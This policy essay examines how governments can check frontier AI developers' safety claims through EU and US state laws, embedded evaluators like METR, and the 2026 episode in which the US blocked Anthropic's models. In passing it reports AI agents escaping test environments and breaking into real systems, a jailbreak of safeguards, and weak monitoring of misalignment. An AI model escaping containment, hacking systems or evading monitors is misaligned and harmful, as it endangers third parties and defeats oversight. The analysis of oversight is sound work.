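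A government without access to internal data has little basis for choosing between these accounts. An outside organisation collected METR's evidence, which is an advantage over DeepMind's, but it covers only one company. Support for the forecast that AI will widen developers' lead is therefore moderate for Anthropic and uncertain for other companies. If the effect is real, a delay before release matters more even if its length stays the same. For example, if a company's best internal model is three months ahead of its public one and progress doubles in speed, those three months will contain as much improvement as six months did before.

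### What four laws require

Four laws that bear on unreleased models are in force or soon will be. The table lists a revenue threshold for two state laws, $500 million a year in each case.

| Law | Whom it covers | What developers must show | To whom | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Documents, incident reports and, on demand, the model | The Commission's AI Office | Probably covered, with less detailed reports |
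| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those above the threshold | Safety framework, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | The public and the state Office of Emergency Services | Covered, but key terms are vague |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers above the threshold | Much the same, plus registration | The public and the Department of Financial Services | Covered, with the same vague terms |
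| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Evidence for an annual independent audit | A private auditor | Depends on the scope of the audit |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and, if those are insufficient, to evaluate the models themselves. The Commission can request access to source code and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. UK AISI and CAISI can get comparable access only if developers agree to it.

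It is less certain that these powers extend to unreleased models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues fairly convincingly that they often do. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and it treats a general-purpose model as on the market once the provider builds it into such a system. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but that exemption should not cover an AI that helps a company develop its next commercial product. A model that an American developer uses only in its American offices may still fall outside the Act, because nobody has put it into service in Europe.

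Even when the Act applies, the AI Office learns less about models used only internally than about released ones. The EU's Code of Practice, which many developers have signed, requires a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when the developer places it on the market. For an internal model, the office receives mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, along with reports of serious incidents.

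The Commission may soon test its powers on Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, the Commission had asked the companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models, and some lawyers argued that the law's exemption for research covers such testing. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

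California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around human oversight. They also send the state confidential summaries of these internal assessments every quarter. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who work on such risks if they report concerns, and large developers must give them an anonymous channel for doing so.

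The law leaves much to the developer's judgement. A developer has to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law does not define the word. The developer also decides when it has changed a model enough to require a new disclosure. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March its abilities may be quite different, although no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure.

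A published framework doesn't have to limit what a company does internally. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contained nothing binding on internal deployment (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and had argued for a stronger version.

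New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies most of California's provisions. It gives developers only 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, but has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections. It also requires large developers to register with the state and renew their registration every two years. This partly solves the circular problem, because New York will know which companies to ask, though it still won't know which models they have. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is about 0.2 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of Grok 4's final training run.

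Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. If auditors must check that a company follows its own safety framework, and the framework covers internal use, they will need to examine unreleased models. The audits could then give officials an independent way to check what a company tells them, which the other two state laws do not provide.

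Congress could override parts of all three state laws. A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, and that later leaked, would have replaced significant parts of state law, according to Calvin.

### A right to documents and the skill to read them

A legal right to information helps a government judge a developer's claims only if someone in the government can interpret it. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff but no right to see training logs. California's Office of Emergency Services has a right to summaries of internal risks, but it mostly handles wildfires, earthquakes and floods. New York's Department of Financial Services has long experience of examining banks, which should help it question a company's management but not assess a model's hacking ability.

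The AI Office has more relevant staff. When the Commission set it up in 2024, it announced that the office would employ more than 140 people, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists and administrators. If half of them were technical, the office would still have fewer technical staff than UK AISI, and it has to enforce the law on many companies as well as test models. It can appoint outside experts, which could make up part of the difference, but they would come from the same small group of people whom the institutes and the developers are trying to hire.

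An earlier METR review shows what a skilled reader can find. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR also judged that the survey had too few respondents and that its answers were too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

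Even a skilled state official could not have found the missing answer from a summary of the same survey, because it would show only in the underlying data. An official who had the data but no training in survey design might have missed the other problems. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give their agencies summaries but no dedicated team of testers, so for now the laws do more to create a record that investigators could use after an accident than to let officials contradict a developer beforehand.

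### Evaluators who work inside the companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Amodei promised in September 2026 to bring in such a team and urged other frontier companies to do the same. Frontier developers also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR's team had begun work. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff have company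 equipment, office space and the use of internal tools. If the arrangement works as Anthropic intends, it will give outsiders a view of training that UK AISI has reportedly never had.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

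| Arrangement | What the assessors see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal version of the company's risk report | Could veto or redact |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews with staff | Could redact anything not already public |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Almost what an employee sees | Can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
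| The four assessors at OpenAI | An agreed scope for each | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The loss of the veto, which Boero (2026) put in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, is an improvement. But a right to redact can still leave the public with little evidence. METR freely shared the main conclusions of its study of research speed, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and which conclusions depended on it.

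Anthropic had made no redactions in METR's October review, even though it had the right to block the review entirely. It probably redacted nothing because METR saw far less for that review and so had fewer secrets to reveal. If that is the usual pattern, deeper access will make assessors better informed but their findings harder for the public to check.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The October review was Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from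 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

METR read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples made METR think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who had read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold the examples, since they could show an attacker or a model how to avoid the monitors, but the omission still made the company look better.

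The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

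The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR, an outside body, used the company's own data to question its judgement and published the disagreement. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has clearly done this on a question about internal research.

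METR's involvement also led Anthropic to discover an incident involving Claude that it hadn't known about. The company had searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests for cases in which Claude might have reached the open internet, and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering records for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

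### Whether the authority moves to the state

When METR contradicts Anthropic, some of the company's expert authority may pass to METR, but the state doesn't automatically gain any. Mowshowitz observed that METR's study led many people to expect faster progress. They could examine the published test scores, so they were persuaded partly by argument. But to the extent that they trusted METR because it had seen evidence they hadn't, they deferred to it in the strict sense that Liese and colleagues use. A minister who accepted the finding on that basis would be relying on a private expert, though one that doesn't sell models.

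Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that private auditors should have a large role. They reject full publication because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details confidential and because outsiders would need expertise to interpret what was published. They also argue that society should not depend entirely on governments having enough skill and speed. Financial auditors already solve a similar problem by examining confidential accounts and publishing conclusions that investors can use. An AI auditor could likewise examine a whole company, including its unreleased models, its security and how its managers make decisions about safety.

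Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They say that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, so even a good audit today would not settle whether a developer had hidden something important.

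Gyges (2026) criticises the proposal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and unable to act without the company's permission. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to decline the work. He also objects to the comparison with bank supervisors, because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

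METR's published findings count against the charge that it is captive. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, and in November it questioned whether the company had crossed its own threshold. Mowshowitz adds that METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they believed. The objection about revocable access is harder to answer, because an assessor that wants to return next year has a reason to soften a damaging finding. Six people also have to choose a few questions to ask about all the work inside a frontier developer.

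To address these problems, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, and alternatives to the usual practice of companies paying their own auditors. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now assess OpenAI and stand to gain from a market in audits. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but governments should not rely on auditors alone to design the rules for auditing.

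Private assessors can also study several developers from the inside, which no single developer can do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents that METR ran inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. With staff or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI, METR may come to know more about how the leading companies compare than any of them does, and more than any government. Officials could then end up deferring to one small nonprofit on questions such as whether AI research is accelerating out of control.

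A state can gain some of this authority by seeing what the assessors see. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should read METR's full report. They would need staff who could interpret it, but METR's analysis would save them much of the work. Governments could also put their own testers on the assessors' teams, or require auditors to give unredacted reports to a public body, which Brundage and colleagues would allow in some cases.

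The same paper proposes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Private experts could then do the daily work while the state kept the final say on what counts as a sound audit. But the nonprofit's staff would have to be able to tell a thorough examination of a training run from a superficial one, and few people outside the developers can.

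## When government findings carry weight in decisions

Officials who can test a model may still rely on someone else's judgement of it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. CAISI, the department's testing centre, had apparently run tests only days earlier, but the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. A developer loses expert authority only if decision-makers turn to another source, so the effect of government testing depends on who trusts the tester and who must consider its findings, as well as on how good its tests are.

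### Four conditions

A government body's findings are most likely to displace a company's when four conditions hold:

1. The body is independent of the company, so it can gather its own evidence and its staff gain nothing by pleasing the developer.
2. The body is independent of political pressure. Politicians may reject its findings but can't dictate or bury them.
3. Other people can see the findings, or at least enough of them to cite and question.
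4. The findings have a place in the decision, meaning that decision-makers get them in time and have to consider them.

Publication matters little for a minister who gets a private briefing, but much more for legislators, judges and hospital managers, who can defer only to findings that reach them. A government body doesn't need legal power to stop a release for its findings to carry weight, because it can still persuade a minister who has that power. Advisers often gain influence by being close to the people in power, which makes it hard to stay independent of politicians while having a place in their decisions.

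### Whose judgement counted after the Mythos announcement

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it both warned of the model's dangers and planned the response. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the company first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms so they could fix flaws in their own software. It then added about 40 more US software companies in consultation with American security agencies. At that stage, the US government appears to have accepted Anthropic's account of the danger and worked within the company's plan.

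Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, cautioned that early claims about Mythos might overstate the immediate threat, because similar warnings had accompanied earlier tools, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, was meanwhile warning of risks to the whole financial system. Without government testers, a minister would have had to choose between a company's claims about its own product and the doubts of a respected sceptic who had not tested it.

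Two days after UK AISI published its results, Jarvis and the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote to business leaders that AI models were becoming able to find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them, work that had previously required rare expertise. The ministers cited UK AISI's evaluation as evidence.

UK AISI and Anthropic agreed, so the letter can't show for certain whose finding persuaded the ministers. But the ministers would have struggled to send it if UK AISI had reported that Mythos failed its tests. They also chose to cite the institute to readers who might have discounted a developer's claims about its own model. UK AISI needed Anthropic's consent to test Mythos, which limited its independence, but its findings were public within a week and ministers had them before they acted.

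American officials lost some confidence in Anthropic over the next two months, mostly because of a disagreement about who should have access to Mythos, which testing on a cyber range could not have settled. According to Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, that would get access, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a telecommunications firm quickly once the government asked. By early June the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls.

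### How the administration blocked Mythos and Fable

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards against use in hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past the safeguards (a jailbreak) and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

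Accounts differ on what happened on June 12. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak. In the late afternoon, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national, including those in the US, could use the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone by about 10 p.m.

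According to We Got This Covered, a senior White House official told Politico that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings. Anthropic didn't deny that there was a problem, but it called the finding "a narrow potential jailbreak" and argued that people could get the same results from other models already available. Cybersecurity experts later made a similar point in an open letter.

So the dispute was mainly about how much the jailbreak mattered. To judge that, testers would have to compare what an attacker could do with the jailbroken Fable to what the same attacker could do with other models. The experts' letter did not settle this, because the same weakness is more dangerous in a more capable model. UK AISI and CAISI are well suited to make this comparison, since they test many companies' models on the same tasks. If the administration had such a comparison on June 12, it has not told the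 public.

Transformer reported that CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, had been briefed on the model's abilities, and that the centre's own evaluations seemed to have had little influence. It described the decision as the outcome of a contest among people the president listens to, including Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. It listed seven officials who took part in the White House's early discussions, none of whom worked for CAISI, though Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

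Officials may have had other motives. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a fear that China might copy the model. The administration had also been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract, because the company wanted to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks denied any connection. CAISI's results are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials overruled them, ignored them or agreed with them.

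Anthropic lost expert authority that day, since officials heard its assessment and rejected it. Some of that authority went to the NSA and some to Amazon. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and officials probably found its warning easier to believe because it could hurt that investment. One company can therefore displace another as the expert without any increase in the government's own evaluation capacity.

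Anthropic objected more to the government's procedure than to its power to intervene. In a statement reported by ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Such a process would give a body like CAISI a formal role in the decision, which CAISI did not have in June.

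### How the models came back

CAISI had a larger role in restoring access to the models. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, hoping to show that it had already dealt with the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's changes insufficient, and that the company then made more (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Agency heads gradually approved the result. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review, and the models returned the next day (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

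This is the clearest known case of CAISI contradicting an American developer and getting its way. If the official is right, Anthropic restored the models later and with stronger safeguards because the testers were not satisfied the first time. But the story rests on one anonymous official, who had reason to present the episode as an orderly technical review. It also does not separate CAISI's judgement from the NSA's. Anthropic may have complied without believing the testers, because it could not restore its models without satisfying them.

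Politics also affected the reopening. Transformer reported that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Earlier press accounts said officials had demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, although many experts say every current model can be jailbroken in some way. If officials did demand that, they must have settled for less, and the public does not know what standard the final version met.

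CAISI played an even larger part in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release in late June. CAISI then ran more tests, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on July 7 that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead, and the model became generally available two days later.

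The White House disputed that description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". If that is right, CAISI's tests had no formal role in the decision, and OpenAI could have ignored them. But OpenAI had good reason to wait for an informal sign of approval after the action against Anthropic.

Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". A developer that changes its model because government experts found a real problem is deferring to them or learning from them. But Altman's praise is weak evidence because he was speaking on the day of a launch that had needed the administration's goodwill.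 OpenAI's model card also lists no vulnerabilities found by CAISI.

| Decision in 2026 | Who prompted it | Known government evidence | CAISI's reported role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 12 | Amazon | NSA's check of the jailbreak | Tests days earlier, with little influence |
| Limit GPT-5.6, June 25 | Two White House offices | Not public | None known |
| Reopen Mythos 5 and Fable 5, July 1 | Anthropic, with support from Bessent and Wiles | Review of Anthropic's fixes | Rejected the first fixes, with the NSA |
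| Release GPT-5.6 generally, July 9 | OpenAI | CAISI's tests | Tested the model |

CAISI had more influence over decisions to release models than over decisions to block them, possibly in part because it had more time. Officials blocked Mythos and Fable within about a day of hearing from Jassy, but lifting the block took nearly three weeks, which gave testers time to try each fix and report. For technical findings to influence decisions in an emergency, someone must run the tests beforehand and officials must know whom to call.

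### What CAISI may publish

On June 9, while Anthropic was releasing Fable, the press reported that the administration had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described the order as covering public reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. The reported order came a week after an executive order gave the NSA the main role in classified cyber testing.

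The halt cannot have covered everything. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2 on the centre's page, and the Chinese company Z.ai did not release that model until June 16. In late July, CAISI also published its joint test with UK AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. But ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had started asking why. Most likely, the order stopped reports on American frontier models and left CAISI free to publish on Chinese ones, at least through July. Either ABC News described the restriction a little too broadly, or the administration tightened it later.

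UK AISI publishes results on hacking abilities without the details of its tasks, so it is possible to keep dangerous information from criminals without halting publication completely. Halting publication for only some models also damages CAISI's standing, even if every report it publishes is accurate. A hospital choosing between an American and a Chinese model could read the government's findings only on the Chinese one, and would not know whether the American one had the same flaw.

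Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on June 26. Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible, mainly for the sake of American competitiveness. He argued that open findings help American researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe products. He welcomed the NSA's involvement and wanted the two bodies to work together. He also noted that the executive order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The halt seems not to have affected CAISI's reports on Chinese models, the part of its work that Budd praised most.

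The administration has kept other records from the public. In September it reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the voluntary testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents anyway.

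### Moving CAISI closer to the president

Budd sent his letter to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI, only received a copy. This matched how control of the centre was actually divided. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information on October 12, reports that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre with him about six months earlier.

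According to the same report, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. It isn't clear whether the three had moved by then.

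The move could fix the main problem CAISI had in June, when its testers had examined a new model but other people decided what to do about it. CAISI's leaders would more often be present for such decisions if they worked for Kratsios and Cairncross, whose offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Supporters of the move also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

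Critics fear that officials might alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Suppose the centre found a serious flaw in an American model shortly before the president planned to celebrate its launch. Staff who worked for the White House would have to report the flaw to the people whose plans it would upset, and those people could keep it from everyone else.

The critics may overestimate how much independence CAISI still has. The White House had already removed one director after four days, and the administration stopped CAISI's reports on leading models while it was still in the Commerce Department. Because politicians could already stop CAISI from publishing, moving it closer to them would reduce its independence only slightly. But the move would make political control routine, and a later administration that wanted an independent centre would have to rebuild it.

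Congress could easily require officials to consider CAISI's findings before blocking a model, without putting CAISI's staff in the White House, but none of the proposals described here would do so. According to Transformer, the House science committee's bill calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into a separate agency within the department. Some legislators have considered moving it to the Departments of Energy, War or State, since the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth may conflict with CAISI's safety work. The broader draft bill would have CAISI license the private organisations that audit models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

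### Influence without powers at UK AISI

UK AISI has influenced its government more regularly. Transformer reported that the institute contributes to regulation elsewhere in government and works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). UK AISI's chief technology officer also advised the prime minister until the end of September 2026. Developers list the institute's findings in their system cards. A company that changes its safeguards after a test and credits UK AISI has accepted the institute's finding on that point, even though British law did not require it to.

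The institute's letter of November 29 led to a change of policy within a day. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and asked UK AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The government also said that its Budget had put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement does not break down the sum, so UK AISI's share is unclear.

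On November 28, the day before he received the letter, Burnham also spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He asked them what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. The last question was about policy, on which the companies have no special expertise.

He also had evidence from outside UK AISI and the companies. He told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript Byrne published. Better detection or more willingness to report could explain part of the increase, but victims' reports still let the government learn about the danger without a developer's permission.

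UK AISI does less well on publication. It says its work is too sensitive to publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives. Burnham chose to publish the November letter, which supported his plans for the G20, but nobody outside government can know whether he would have published a letter that undermined them.

Some people around the institute also have ties to developers. Rishi Sunak, who founded it, became a senior adviser to Anthropic after leaving office. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records one meeting with the company while he was prime minister, as part of a roundtable, and found no suggestion that he had made any decision in expectation of the job. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a parliamentarian raised a similar concern about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who took a global lobbying role.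 Neither man tests models, so these appointments are more relevant to the advice ministers hear than to the quality of UK AISI's results.

### Is UK AISI still fit for purpose?

The loss of early access in September led British politicians and journalists to ask whether a purely voluntary system could last. On October 13 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who said they had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. UK AISI and senior officials appeared last, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Ten days later, in The House magazine, Taylor asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose (*The UK's AI Security Institute*, 2026). She credited it with keeping Britain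 in touch with American and Chinese progress but thought it was in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) praises UK AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise and lists ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of a legal right to examine models, independent checks on companies' safety claims and any power to stop a release. It also warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". In that situation a government has to choose between its own experts and a developer's, and British law has no procedure for doing so.

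A year earlier the government had seen less need for new powers. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether UK AISI would get binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to *AI Security Institute*. That approach suits a bank's AI tool for assessing loans, because the financial regulator already supervises the bank. It's much less suited to a model that a developer has not released or uses only internally.

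There is a reasonable case for keeping UK AISI free of regulatory powers. Developers have given it models with safeguards switched off, partly because it could not use what it found to punish them. If it could impose fines, companies might hand over only what their lawyers advised, and researchers who joined to do science might end up preparing legal cases. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching its technical staff. They think it could be an honest broker between countries because neither AI superpower controls it.

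A right to examine models would have limited reach. The committee notes that most developers of the leading models have their headquarters in the US or China, outside British jurisdiction. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a British law that applied to models on sale in Britain would not have given UK AISI access to it.

UK AISI should probably do the testing, while ministers or a separate regulator hold any power to restrict a model. This would fit the committee's view that decisions about acceptable risk belong to a government accountable to Parliament. Ministers could also be required to explain publicly why they followed the company's assessment when it differed from UK AISI's, which would make the institute's advice harder to ignore.

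### The trade-off between competence and control

Both governments face a tradeoff that Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl describe in *Competence versus Control* (2020). Governments often work through other bodies because those bodies have expertise, credibility, legitimacy or practical capacity that the government lacks. A government that puts competence first risks losing control, because it needs the competent body and that body can cause it problems. Tight control, however, keeps the body from developing or using its competence, and the policy can fail as a result.

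The White House has mostly chosen to control CAISI. It removes directors, decides what the centre may publish and may now supervise its leaders directly. This is likely to make the centre less competent, since an expert who could earn far more at a company has less reason to join a centre whose work may never appear in public. It will also make the centre less credible. If allies or judges suspect that officials edited CAISI's findings, those findings will be less useful to the White House the next time it wants to justify blocking a model.

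Britain has given UK AISI more freedom, which carries the opposite risk. Ministers who can't evaluate its work may come to depend on it much as they once depended on the companies, and it could promote its own priorities. The risk is modest for now because the institute cannot give orders and DSIT controls its budget. It would grow if Parliament gave the institute power over model releases.

The trade-off also applies when governments rely on developers to make the developers' own models safe. In April the US administration largely let Anthropic decide how to handle Mythos Preview. In June it shut down the company's new models within a day, and in September the president was again asking companies for "tremendous self-policing". Abbott and colleagues expect such arrangements to be unstable, because a government that corrects one failure becomes exposed to the other. These events fit their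 theory, though personal hostility between officials and Anthropic also explains some of what happened.

A government can soften the trade-off by letting ministers choose which risks a testing body studies, set its budget and decide what to do about its findings, while barring them by law from changing or suppressing the results. Many countries run their national statistics offices this way. For AI, the law would need an exception for dangerous details, and someone other than the minister would have to decide which details were dangerous.

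### When trust falls without new knowledge

Officials can also stop deferring to developers without learning to judge models themselves. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said trust in AI had suffered because of recent incidents in which agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. After one incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, the parliamentarian who had raised Clifford's appointment asked the government whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Officials can learn from an incident that a safeguard failed, but they still need staff and access to find out whether the developer has fixed the cause.

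Resignations and warnings from staff have a more complicated effect, because they can reduce trust in the company while increasing trust in the person who speaks out. In September Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could threaten the human species within ten years, and Burnham faced questions about the warning in the Commons, according to AJ Bell. People believe such a researcher largely because he works at the company. When MPs listened to former employees in October, they were likewise relying on knowledge the witnesses had gained at the companies they criticised.

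Polls give politicians a motive to act but no technical evidence. If a survey shows that voters distrust AI companies, a minister may find it easier to reject a developer's assurance, even if the assurance is true. Distrust can be a sensible response to a company that has often been wrong, but officials can't learn from it which safeguard is weak or how to fix it. Voters who distrust companies also don't automatically trust government testers, who can have accidents too, as UK AISI did when AI agents in its tests acted against real organisations.

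Trust lost through incidents or public anger may also be easier to regain. If officials have built no technical capacity of their own in the meantime, a year without accidents or a more persuasive chief executive could restore a company's standing. Even while distrust lasts, a ministry may have to ask the developer what an AI agent did, because the developer holds the logs.

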